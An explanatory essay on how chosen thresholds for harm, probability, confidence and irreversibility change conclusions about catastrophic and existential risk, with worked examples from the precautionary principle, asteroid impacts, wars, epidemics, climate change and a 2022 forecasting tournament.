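# How far conclusions about catastrophic risk depend on thresholds for harm, confidence and irreversibility

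## What is a threshold in a judgement about risk?

A threshold in a judgement about risk is a cut-off that determines whether a possible harm counts. A risk, in the usual technical sense, is an undesirable outcome paired with its probability. An insurer uses a threshold when it classes every storm costing over $10 billion as a catastrophe, and an engineer uses one when leaving out of a safety study any failure likely to occur less than once in a million years. People who assess risks need thresholds because they cannot study every conceivable harm. But two hazards that differ very little can fall on opposite sides of a threshold, so a judgement about which one matters may depend more on where the threshold is set than on what is known about the hazards.

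Much of the theory of these thresholds comes from arguments over the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before the evidence is conclusive. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) traces it back at least to German environmental legislation of the 1970s. International agreements on ozone-depleting chemicals, biodiversity and climate change have since adopted it. Throughout, critics have complained that nobody knows when it applies, a complaint that is largely about missing thresholds.

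### Harm, probability, confidence and irreversibility

A harm threshold is the size of loss, in deaths, money or hectares of forest, for example, at or above which an outcome counts as catastrophic or unacceptable. The philosopher Martin Peterson uses utility, a number for how good or bad an agent considers an outcome. On his definition, outcome *o* is a catastrophe for agent *i* when u<sub>i</sub>(o) ≤ n, where n is some fixed level. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* applies this definition to an Austrian case. The Kaprun train accident killed 155 people, and the regional governor called it a catastrophe. Traffic on Austrian roads killed 552 people in a single year, but few people would call that a catastrophe. On Peterson's definition, the difference depends on what counts as a single outcome. Each road crash falls far short of the threshold, but if 155 extra road deaths all followed from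 one decision to raise the speed limit, one might well count them together, and the total would reach the threshold. A harm threshold given only as a number is therefore incomplete until someone specifies whether to sum losses over an event, a year or a policy.

A probability threshold is the probability below which people ignore or tolerate a possible outcome. The de minimis principle sets such a threshold by allowing people to disregard sufficiently improbable outcomes, though philosophers dispute whether any version of it is defensible. Sandin and colleagues discuss a food colouring with an assumed cancer risk of 1 in 10<sup>19</sup> over a 70-year life. Critics argue that a precautionary rule would, absurdly, have to ban the colouring, but a defender of precaution who adopts a probability threshold can leave it on the market. Applying a threshold also takes less information than calculating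 an average over outcomes, which requires an estimate of each probability, because one only has to judge whether a probability is above or below the threshold.

A confidence threshold is how strong the evidence for a claim must be before a decision relies on it. Most formulations of the precautionary principle lack one. Sandin and colleagues cite Sweden's 1985 chemicals legislation as a rare exception because it required a "reasonable scientific foundation" before precautionary measures. Courts still have to decide much of what that phrase means.

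An irreversibility threshold is the recovery time or restoration cost beyond which people treat a loss as permanent. A forest that needs 80 years to grow back counts as a permanent loss under a 50-year threshold but not under a 100-year one.

### Probability and confidence

The probability of an outcome and the strength of the evidence for that probability are easy to confuse, partly because people use the word "uncertain" for both. In a hypothetical example, a rocket has failed on 100 of its 10,000 launches, and a single untested model puts the chance of an ecological collapse at 1%, though modest changes to the model's inputs give anything from 0.01% to 10%. Both best estimates are 1%, so both hazards exceed a probability threshold of 0.5%, but only the rocket meets a strict confidence threshold. Another study would barely change the rocket estimate but could bring the collapse estimate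 below 0.5%.

Real hazards vary in the same way. The chance that an asteroid hits the Earth is small, and scientists can calculate it with good confidence. The probabilities are much harder to estimate for solar geoengineering, a deliberate intervention to offset global warming, which Stefánsson (2018) uses as an example in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*. A policymaker may have reliable evidence that it would make a warming catastrophe somewhat less likely, and may also suspect that something so new would make some unforeseen disaster more likely, but be unable to quantify either change. Stefánsson thinks such judgements deserve less weight than probabilities drawn from long-run frequencies, but that ignoring them would be unreasonable. This seems right, and it means that weak evidence for a danger is a poor reason to call the danger improbable.

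The opposite confusion is also possible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the bioethicist David Resnik would have people take reasonable measures against threats that are serious and "plausible", meaning that good scientific arguments support the hypothesis. He accepts that a threat can be plausible even if almost nobody expects it to happen. Even specialists use the vocabulary loosely. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes a de minimis condition as "a fixed evidential threshold", but Sandin and colleagues, whom he cites for it, define it by probability and treat the required degree of evidence as a separate device.

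### Chosen cut-offs and physical ones

People choose the thresholds above, but other thresholds exist in nature. Randall's *Risk and Precaution* explains that fisheries and other living systems have limits, and that a system under too much stress may undergo a sudden and harmful shift. The location of such a limit, or tipping point, does not depend on what anyone decides, so a biologist can be wrong about it. Whether a catastrophe begins at one million deaths or at ten million is a choice, and although one answer may serve a purpose better than the other, neither can be wrong in the same way.

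Regulators often base a chosen threshold on a physical one and leave a margin between them. To estimate an acceptable dose for humans, toxicologists take a level of exposure that proved acceptable in animal experiments and divide it, usually by 100. The animals' response is a biological fact, but the factor of 100 is a convention that allows for uncertainty about how the results apply to people. A more cautious regulator could choose 1,000 without disputing the experiments.

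### The thresholds in Principle 15

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, contains several chosen thresholds but doesn't give a value for any of them. The declaration's signatories agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" must not be a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation.

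"Serious" requires a harm threshold. "Irreversible" requires an irreversibility threshold, and because the two are joined by "or", permanent but slight damage would seem to qualify too. "Threats" requires a probability threshold, or at least some standard of plausibility, since almost any activity might conceivably do serious damage. "Full scientific certainty" comes closest to a stated value, but the wording only bars a government from waiting for certainty. It doesn't specify whether a strong suspicion is enough or whether several good studies must agree. "Cost-effective" adds a threshold for what the protection may cost.

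Two governments could sign Principle 15, agree on every fact about a pesticide and still disagree about whether to restrict it. Both could also comply while doing nothing. Sandin and colleagues call Principle 15 an "argumentative" version of the precautionary principle, because it restricts which arguments people may use and prescribes no action. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who runs a risky activity with no precautions therefore complies fully, so long as they do not cite scientific uncertainty as their excuse.

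The Wingspread Statement, written in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, is more demanding. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even without full scientific proof of cause and effect. Turner and Hartzell read it as lowering the harm threshold to any harm at all, but they find the required evidence and the required measure as vague as before.

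### The general form of a precautionary rule

The many versions of the precautionary principle share a structure, which two philosophers worked out separately. In 1999 Per Sandin showed that most versions that prescribe action reduce to the claim that if there is an uncertain threat, some kind of action is obligatory. Applying this claim requires specifying which hazards it covers, how much evidence short of certainty triggers it, which measures it refers to, and whether those measures are mandatory or merely permitted. In 2002 Neil Manson divided the principle into a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. Together these form a rule such as "if there is this much evidence of this kind of harm, take this measure".

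Randall states the same idea with explicit cut-offs, saying that one should use a remedy more potent than R when evidence stronger than E indicates a threat more serious than T. E is a confidence threshold. T combines a harm threshold with a probability threshold, because he measures a threat by both its magnitude and its likelihood.

Manson used this structure to examine the weakest possible knowledge condition. His "catastrophe principle" requires a precaution whenever an activity might lead to catastrophe. But the precaution might also lead to catastrophe, so the rule can also forbid the precaution it requires. (Pascal's wager has the same weakness. If the mere possibility of hell is a reason to believe in God, the mere possibility of a god who punishes self-interested belief is a reason not to.) Turner and Hartzell point out the opposite problem, which is that a rule requiring too much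 evidence no longer applies under scientific uncertainty, the situation it was meant for.

Steel argues that no fixed evidence requirement is enough by itself, because the harms of a precaution may also meet it, and then the rule recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it. He proposes first choosing a safety target and defining harm as missing it, then adopting the least demanding evidence requirement under which the rule does not forbid what it recommends. If he is right, nobody can choose a confidence threshold sensibly without first looking at the harm threshold and the available precautions.

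### Two hazards

Two invented hazards can illustrate how thresholds work. Hazard A has a 2% chance of killing 1 million people, and hazard B has a 0.1% chance of killing 1 billion. A hazard's expected loss is the probability of each outcome multiplied by the loss it would cause, added up over all outcomes. Each hazard here has only one bad outcome, so the expected deaths are 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 for A and 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 for B.

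| Rule | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold of 10 million deaths | drops out | stays |
| Probability threshold of 1% | stays | drops out |
| Both thresholds together | drops out | drops out |
| Expected deaths, with no threshold | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

Each threshold looks reasonable alone, but an analyst who applies both, perhaps because one came from a definition of catastrophe and the other from office practice, reports that there is nothing to worry about. Yet B's expected toll is fifty times A's. If $1 billion would halve either risk, spending it on A would prevent 10,000 expected deaths at $100,000 each, while spending it on B would prevent 500,000 at $2,000 each. The probability threshold therefore excludes the risk on which the money would save more lives. A confidence threshold could also exclude B and keep A if B's 0.1% rested on one disputed model and A's 2% on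 a long record of accidents.

Someone who decides by expected value alone needs none of these cut-offs. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Stefánsson points out that when we choose by expected utility, whether an outcome falls below some catastrophe line matters only through its effect on that average.

### The break-even probability

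Expected loss does, however, yield one threshold that nobody has to stipulate. Let a precaution cost C and remove a share e of a risk that has probability p and loss L. Without the precaution the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is (1 − e)pL. The precaution therefore saves epL, and it covers its cost in expectation when epL ≥ C. Dividing both sides by eL gives the break-even probability, the probability of harm at which the expected benefit equals the cost:

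p* = C/(eL)

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion (C) and would halve (e = 0.5) the risk of a $1 trillion loss (L). The threshold p* is then $1 billion divided by $500 billion, or 0.2%, and the decision-maker only needs to know whether p is above or below that. If the precaution removes a tenth of the risk instead of half, p* rises to 1%. If it still halves the risk but the loss is $10 trillion, p* falls to 0.02%.

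A fixed probability threshold does not change with the stakes in this way, so it can conflict with the break-even probability. With the original figures, a hazard with a probability of 0.5% easily justifies the precaution, which costs $1 billion and has an expected saving of $2.5 billion, but an official who ignores everything under 1% will never calculate this. A hazard with a probability of 2% exceeds the official's threshold but does not justify a measure whose break-even probability is 5%.

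The formula gives every dollar of loss the same weight, however large the total, but cautious people do not. Randall observes that individuals may be comfortable relying on average outcomes when a bet is repeated and the possible loss is small relative to what they own, but refuse favourable bets that could leave them unable to keep betting. They also pay more for insurance than their expected losses. Someone who gives each dollar of a catastrophic loss double weight replaces L with 2L, which lowers p* in the first example from 0.2% to 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the precaution brings no catastrophic risk of its own.

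### What happens when a threshold moves

The exceedance probability is the probability that losses will exceed a stated size. If hazards A and B are independent and are the only hazards, the probability of more than 500,000 deaths is 1 − (0.98 × 0.999), or about 2.1%, and the probability of more than 10 million deaths is 0.1%. Two analysts with identical beliefs about both hazards can therefore publish figures for "the risk of catastrophe" that differ by a factor of 21 if one sets the threshold at 500,000 deaths and the other at 10 million.

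A switching point is the value of a threshold at which the recommended policy changes. Suppose a government pays for protection against every hazard that meets its harm threshold, and no others. It protects people from both hazards A and B if the threshold is 1 million deaths or fewer, from only B if it is above 1 million and no more than 1 billion, and from neither if it is higher. The switching points are therefore 1 million and 1 billion. The budget is the same whether ministers decide that catastrophe begins at 10 million deaths or at 100 million. But if they are choosing between 500,000 and 10 million, their choice determines whether the government protects people from hazard A.

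## How does the size of a risk change when the harm threshold moves?

Researchers agree that a global catastrophe must cause enormous harm but disagree about how much. One published definition sets the minimum somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths. Another sets it at the death of a quarter of humanity, or about 2 billion people today. How much the choice of threshold changes the size of the risk depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger, which varies by hazard.

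### Published definitions

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) loosely define a global catastrophic risk as a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage would not qualify. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion would qualify, even if it spared some region of the world. They leave the range between these examples vague because they see no need yet for a precise cut-off. Both pairs of figures imply that one death is equivalent to $1 million of damage.

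Later sources state the definition differently. Baum's 2009 review of the book gives a cut-off of roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, which removes the vague interval. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) keeps the interval but gives its dollar range as $10<sup>9</sup> to $10<sup>12</sup>, both a tenth of the original amounts.

Definitions based on a share of the population are much stricter. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993), a study of the danger from asteroids and comets, defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 25% of humanity. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues for the Global Challenges Foundation, sets the threshold at 10%. Other definitions use no number. In *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, for example, Baum (2019) prefers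 to define a global catastrophe as the collapse of modern global civilisation.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, around 3% of those then alive, so its status depends on the definition.

| Lower bound | Deaths in a population of 8 billion | Does the 1918 pandemic qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | 10 million | yes |
| 10% of humanity | 800 million | no |
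| 25% of humanity | 2 billion | no |
| Collapse of civilisation | no fixed number | no |

Bostrom and Cirkovic write that global catastrophes have occurred many times, and their examples include the Taiping Rebellion, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Nearly all of their examples fall below a threshold of 10% of the world's population killed. The Black Death is one of the few that might meet it. An analyst who raises the threshold therefore has fewer historical cases to use, and has to rely more on models and expert opinion to estimate the probability of the catastrophes that still count.

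Baum and Barrett object that numerical thresholds are arbitrary and "do not signify any deeper reason for concern". They care about lasting damage to humanity's prospects, which no death toll guarantees. The objection is fair, but defining catastrophe by the collapse of civilisation makes it harder to agree on whether one has happened. Two people can agree that a pandemic killed 9% of humanity and still disagree about whether civilisation collapsed.

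Their method also shows how a threshold can affect spending. To compare ways of reducing risk, they divide the reduction in the probability of global catastrophe by its cost. Severity cancels out because they assign every global catastrophe the same value, a simplification they acknowledge. Suppose one programme would lower the chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by 0.2 percentage points, and another, at the same cost, would lower the chance of a war that kills 2 billion by 0.1 points. If the threshold is 10 million deaths, the pandemic programme scores twice as high, even though it would prevent 20,000 expected deaths and the war programme would prevent 2 million. If the threshold is 10% of humanity, the pandemic programme scores zero.

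The result also depends on how one groups the deaths, as with road deaths in Austria. Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, cites a World Health Organization figure from the early 1990s of 3.6 million pneumonia deaths a year. At that rate, pneumonia passed 10 million deaths in less than three years, yet few people would call it a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic concede that their list of past catastrophes depends on how one separates and classifies "misfortunes and chronic conditions".

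Some recent work still sets no minimum level of harm. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a global catastrophic risk as one that could cause death on a global scale, but measures the benefit of reducing such risks in extra years of survival for the human species. Its results are therefore about extinction, and applying them to a pandemic that killed 10 million people would greatly overstate the benefit of reducing that risk.

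### Tail exponents

The exceedance probability always falls or stays level as the stated loss rises. For many hazards it falls roughly as a power law. If X is the number of deaths in a disaster and m is the smallest disaster under study, then for any x above m

P(X > x) = (m/x)<sup>α</sup>

The tail exponent α determines how fast the probability falls. Raising x tenfold multiplies the probability by 10<sup>−α</sup>, whatever its starting value. The table gives the share of disasters above 10 million deaths that would also exceed a higher threshold.

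| α | Above 100 million | Above 800 million | Above 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 11% | 7% |
| 1 | 10% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 0.14% | 0.035% |

Moving from the 10 million definition to the 25% definition divides the risk by about 14 if α is 0.5, and by about 2,800 if α is 1.5.

Rarer disasters also kill more people, so the share of all expected deaths that lies above a threshold behaves differently from the share of events. To calculate it, one has to put a ceiling on the distribution, because no disaster can kill more people than exist. Let disasters run from m = 10,000 deaths to H = 8 billion. The probability density is proportional to x<sup>−α−1</sup>. Multiplying by x, to count deaths instead of events, gives x<sup>−α</sup>, and integrating from a threshold T up to H gives a quantity proportional to H<sup>1−α</sup> − T<sup>1−α</sup>, divided by 1 − α. Dividing by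 the same integral from m to H leaves

share of expected deaths above T = (H<sup>1−α</sup> − T<sup>1−α</sup>) / (H<sup>1−α</sup> − m<sup>1−α</sup>)

For α = 0.5, the powers are square roots, and with T at 10 million the share is (89,443 − 3,162) / (89,443 − 100), or about 97%. For α = 1.5, the powers are reciprocals of square roots, and the share is (1/3,162 − 1/89,443) / (1/100 − 1/89,443), or about 3%. At α = 1, the formula is undefined and logarithms replace the powers, so the share is ln(800) / ln(800,000), or 49%.

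| α | Expected deaths from events above 10 million | Above 800 million | Above 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 68% | 50% |
| 1 | 49% | 17% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

When α is 0.5, the median disaster kills about 40,000 people and the mean is about 9 million. Only about 3% of disasters kill more than 10 million people, but they account for nearly all the expected deaths, so a threshold of 10 million excludes very few of those deaths. When α is 1.5, the same threshold excludes nearly all the expected deaths, because most of them come from the many disasters near the bottom of the range.

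When α is below 1, the ceiling deserves as much attention as the threshold, because without a ceiling the average would be infinite. Lowering the ceiling from 8 billion to 4 billion reduces the average toll by 29% if α is 0.5, but by less than 0.1% if α is 1.5. An analyst who uses a low exponent is therefore making a strong assumption about the worst case, even when reporting an average.

### Exponents for wars and epidemics

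The historical record suggests low exponents for deaths in wars. *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (Clauset, 2018) fitted a power law to battle deaths in wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and reported an exponent of 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 deaths. That is the exponent of the probability density, so the tail exponent used here is one lower, or 0.53. Mistaking 1.53 for the tail exponent would wrongly imply that the smallest wars, rather than the largest, account for most deaths. *Modeling the Size of Wars* (Cederman, 2003) fitted a straight line to a logarithmic plot of interstate wars from 1820 to 1997 and obtained a tail exponent of 0.41.

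Of wars with over 10,000 deaths, 5.9% would exceed 10 million with Cederman's exponent of 0.41 and 2.6% with Clauset's exponent of 0.53, so a small difference in the exponent more than doubles the estimated share.

Epidemics may have an even heavier tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, examined 72 epidemics and pandemics with at least 1,000 deaths each, going back to antiquity. They found a tail so heavy that, without a ceiling on deaths, the average toll would be infinite, which means an exponent below 1. However, death tolls for ancient plagues are very rough. Small early outbreaks also often went unrecorded, which makes the tail look heavier than it is.

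A power law usually describes only the upper part of a distribution, so all such fits require another cut-off, the smallest event to include. With n events at or above a cut-off c, the standard estimate of the exponent is n divided by the sum of ln(x/c) over those events. For example, eight invented wars might have death tolls of 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million, 3 million and 20 million. A cut-off of 10,000 includes all eight and gives an estimate of 8/23.6, or 0.34, while a cut-off of 1 million includes only three and gives 3/4.1, or 0.73.

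The lower estimate implies that 21% of wars above 10 million deaths would exceed 1 billion, and the higher one implies 3.4%. Raising the cut-off keeps small wars, which may have different causes, from distorting the estimate. But it also discards data, and with only three wars the standard error is roughly 0.4, more than half the estimate. Clauset chose his cut-off with a statistical procedure that looks for the best fit, which is better than picking it by eye, but no procedure can make up for having so few large wars to study.

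No war has killed a billion people, so extending a fitted line that far assumes that whatever produced the wars of the past two centuries would also produce one twenty times deadlier than any of them. Nuclear weapons could make such a war more likely than the line implies, and deterrence could make it less likely.

### One panel, two definitions

Where historical data are lacking, researchers can ask people for estimates. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular hazards. For each hazard, they estimated the probability of crossing two harm thresholds by 2100. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity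 within five years, and defined extinction to include any fall in the population below 5,000. Between forecasts, the participants argued in teams and tried to persuade one another.

The median forecasts were as follows.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters, 10% dead | Superforecasters, extinction | Experts, 10% dead | Experts, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 20% | 6% |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
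| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% |

When the threshold moves from a 10% death toll to extinction, the superforecasters' total falls by a factor of nine and the experts' by a factor of just over three. The two groups therefore disagree much more about extinction, where the experts' figure is six times the superforecasters', than about the 10% toll, where it is about twice as high.

Superforecasters' ranking of nuclear war and AI depends on the threshold. They considered nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. A plausible reason is that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions through blast and famine, but would have to reach almost every inhabited place to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. A foundation that used these forecasts to choose the most probable catastrophe to work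 on would pick nuclear war at the first threshold and AI at the second. The experts considered AI more likely than nuclear war at both thresholds.

These are opinions that nobody can score before 2100. They also date from 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI, so the AI rows are a poor guide to what the same people would say now. But they allow an unusually clean comparison of definitions, because the same people answered both questions about the same period with the same information.

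### How big an asteroid causes a catastrophe?

Scientists studying asteroid risk need to choose a harm threshold, such as the death of a quarter of humanity, and estimate a physical threshold, the size of impact that would kill that many people. For more than thirty years, nobody has been able to determine the physical threshold precisely.

The main worry is dust. Morrison and colleagues explain that a large enough impact would throw fine particles into the stratosphere and block sunlight. A drop of a few degrees Celsius lasting many months would cut harvests around the world, and since few countries store a year's food, mass starvation could follow. They draw on calculations by Toon and colleagues, who found that an impact releasing 100,000 megatons (the energy of 100 billion tonnes of TNT) would affect the climate about as much as the Tambora eruption of 1815. At 1 million megatons, less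 than 1% of sunlight would get through. Toon and colleagues call the range between these two energies a "grey area".

Morrison and colleagues set their nominal threshold within this range, at 500,000 megatons, and expect an impact at least that large about once in 500,000 years. They allow that the threshold could be ten times lower or higher, which for a stony asteroid means a diameter from just under 1 km to just under 4 km.

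Their figures also allow a rough calculation of how the uncertainty affects the risk. They expect a blast like the 1908 Tunguska explosion in Siberia (10 to 20 megatons) every few centuries. Together with the one-in-500,000-year event, this implies a tail exponent for energy of roughly two-thirds. The calculation assumes that every impact above the threshold kills 1.4 billion people, a quarter of the world's population in 1993.

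| Assumed threshold | Average interval | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 megatons | about 110,000 years | about 13,000 |
| 500,000 megatons | 500,000 years | about 2,800 |
| 5 million megatons | about 2.3 million years | about 600 |

The three rows use the same definition of catastrophe and differ only in the belief about what causes one, but the expected toll varies by a factor of more than twenty.

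In the model behind such figures, the death toll jumps abruptly at the threshold. For impacts on land below it, Morrison and colleagues estimate average deaths from blast alone at 2,000 × Y<sup>2/3</sup>, where Y is the energy in megatons. At 500,000 megatons this gives about 13 million deaths. Just above the threshold, the assumed toll is over a hundred times higher. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that the real transition may be gradual and depend on where the asteroid lands. Boslough calls the threshold "fuzzy in addition to being uncertain", because an impact that sets off firestorms could darken the sky, while an equally large one in a deep ocean basin might have little effect worldwide.

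The assumed threshold has nevertheless shaped policy. Chapman and Morrison estimated in 1994 that a threshold of 1.5 km implied a long-run average of 3,000 deaths a year. Boslough credits their analysis with leading to a survey programme and to NASA's 1998 directive to find 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 1 km. There are only about a thousand of these, and they are the brightest and easiest to find. Astronomers exceeded the target, and the estimated average fell to about 100 deaths a year because they learned that the known asteroids were not on course to hit Earth.

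Better surveys reduce uncertainty about the asteroids but not about the threshold. In a presentation of NASA's risk modelling, Mathias (2019) describes global effects as the largest hazard in its assessments, and says the model of those effects is "completely based on assumptions". The model has optimistic, nominal and pessimistic versions, and the consequences it covers range from regional weather disruption to extinction.

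In *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, Baum (2018) argues that there may be no single threshold for global catastrophe. He surveyed the asteroid literature and found detailed work on the physics and the environmental effects of an impact, but much less on what people would do afterwards. He says it omitted some possible human consequences, such as a nuclear war started by a government that mistook an asteroid explosion for an attack. Whether a bad harvest kills 10 million people or 1 billion depends on trade, food stocks and politics at least as much as on how much dust the impact raises.

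As a remedy, he proposes policy boundaries, which are cautious limits like those environmental scientists have proposed for human pressure on the planet. He suggests an asteroid diameter of 100 m for global environmental effects and 1 m for accidental nuclear war. A 100 m asteroid is a fifteenth as wide as one at the 1.5 km threshold, so it carries about 1/3,000 of the energy at the same density and speed. The 100 m boundary includes a margin for ignorance, like the toxicologist's factor of 100, so it does not imply that an asteroid of that size would cause a global catastrophe.

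With the exponent of two-thirds, a 100 m object should hit Earth every one or two thousand years, so several have probably struck since people began farming, without causing any known global disaster. That is some evidence against a physical threshold as low as 100 m, although early farmers did not depend on worldwide trade in food and fertiliser. The 1 m boundary makes sense only as advice about warning systems, since nobody could deflect every object of that size. In 1993, Morrison and colleagues noted that surveillance satellites could already detect natural explosions at high altitude, but that many countries with emerging nuclear capabilities had no access to the data. Sharing the data would cost little compared with a survey of small asteroids.

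### Climate change and asteroids on the same scale

In 2010 a committee of the US National Research Council removed climate change from a table comparing asteroids with other causes of death. The draft table had listed 150,000 deaths a year from climate change, a World Health Organization estimate, and 91 from asteroids. Boslough (2010) objected to the removal in *Minority Opinion*. He also compared the chances that each hazard would cause a global catastrophe this century, using two thresholds for each.

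For asteroids, his best estimate of the threshold for catastrophe was 3 km. He put the probability at zero because astronomers had already found all the asteroids that large. With a threshold of 1.5 km, the probability was 0.0005%. For climate change, he cited models that gave a 2% chance of catastrophe if the threshold was 8°C of warming, and over 20% if it was 4°C. With the lower threshold for each hazard, a climate catastrophe was 40,000 times as likely as an asteroid catastrophe. With his best estimates, he wrote, it was infinitely more probable.

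Climate change ranks first in every combination of thresholds, but the ratio of climate risk to asteroid risk depends on which thresholds are paired. Pairing 8°C with 1.5 km gives 4,000, a tenth of Boslough's figure, and the infinite ratio arises only because he left long-period comets out of the asteroid estimate. The climate probabilities are of historical interest only, since they came from 2009 conference presentations and from emissions scenarios that seemed realistic at the time. The thresholds also measure different things. The usual asteroid model defines catastrophe as the death of a quarter of humanity, whereas Boslough attached no death toll to 4°C or 8°C of warming.

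### Severity bands for climate risk

Two later works define bands of severity by deaths. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) calls the loss of at least 10% of the world's population "global decimation" and uses 25% for global catastrophic risk. Both definitions also require severe disruption of critical global systems, such as food, within years or decades. *Planetary Solvency* (Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and University of Exeter, 2025) uses similar bands and adds a higher one.

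| Share of humanity | Deaths today | *Climate Endgame* | *Planetary Solvency* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | decimation | decimation |
| 25% | 2 billion | global catastrophe | catastrophic |
| 50% | 4 billion | no separate band | extreme |

Some familiar claims about climate change describe a catastrophe only under the lowest thresholds. If the World Health Organization's estimate of 150,000 deaths a year held for a century, the total would be 15 million. That exceeds Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 million, if a century of deaths counts as a single event, but it is only about 0.2% of humanity. Boslough considered the annual figure a lower bound because it left out warming after 2000. Even ten times as many deaths would fall far short of the decimation band, and because they would be spread over a century, they might also not meet the condition that disruption occur within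 years or decades.

Other claims cite numbers large enough for the upper bands but measure something other than deaths. Kemp and colleagues report that by 2070, in a scenario of high emissions and population growth, around 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today. Two billion is about a quarter of today's population, but it is the number of people exposed to extreme heat, many of whom would survive, adapt or move. Estimating deaths from exposure requires assumptions about cooling, crops, migration and war, and Kemp and colleagues call for more research because these links are poorly understood.

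*Planetary Solvency* associates warming of at least 2°C by 2050 with the catastrophic band and at least 3°C with the extreme one. No mortality model produced the bands' death tolls, so these pairings are best read as judgements about how bad things could plausibly get. The report also gives each band a loss of economic output, 25% for catastrophic and 50% for extreme, but an economy can shrink by a quarter without a quarter of the population dying. Boslough's comparison had assumed that catastrophe would take 4°C or 8°C of warming. The temperature that supposedly triggers a catastrophe therefore varies by up to a factor of four between these works, even before anyone estimates how likely each temperature is.

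Researchers disagree about whether climate change is a global catastrophic risk. *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum, 2024) describes a literature in which some studies conclude that it gravely threatens civilisation and others that the harm would be relatively mild. The dispute is partly about evidence, especially about how societies would cope with failed harvests and mass migration, but some of it would disappear if each side stated a death toll and a period. Someone who expects 15 million deaths over the century can consistently call climate change a catastrophe by the 2008 definition and deny that it will decimate humanity.

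## How much of the future must be lost for a catastrophe to be existential?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the value that humanity's future could have had. The harm threshold is therefore a share of the future's value, not a number of deaths. A permanent dictatorship could meet it without killing anyone, while a plague that killed 80% of humanity would not if the survivors soon rebuilt everything. "Most" might mean 51% or 99%, and the choice affects how large existential risk appears and what people should do about it.

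### Definitions by lost potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom began to formalise the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He called a risk "terminal" if it would annihilate its targets or cripple them irreversibly. For one person, that could mean death, severe brain damage or life in prison. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth too early or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Toby Ord shortened this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" in *The Precipice* (2020), since extinction would also destroy that potential.

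The definitions set no numerical threshold for how irreversible a loss must be to count as "permanent", or how large it must be to count as "drastic". "Potential" is ambiguous too, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tests three readings of it. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling would destroy none of it, because a superb future remains possible. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, the definitions would also exclude permanent dictatorships, which are terrible precisely because people will not act that way. She argues that the third reading, the expected value of the future, works, but she would prefer definitions to say "expected value" instead of "potential".

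### Greaves's fraction

Greaves compares the loss from an event with the loss from immediate, painless extinction. Let V<sub>0</sub> be the expected value of the future as things stand, V<sub>C</sub> its expected value if event C happened, and V<sub>X</sub> its expected value if humanity painlessly died out now. Event C is an existential catastrophe when

V<sub>0</sub> − V<sub>C</sub> > g(V<sub>0</sub> − V<sub>X</sub>)

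Here g is Greaves's fraction. She suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable, and she accepts this vagueness because the concept itself is vague. The formula uses only differences in value, so it doesn't require deciding which future has zero value.

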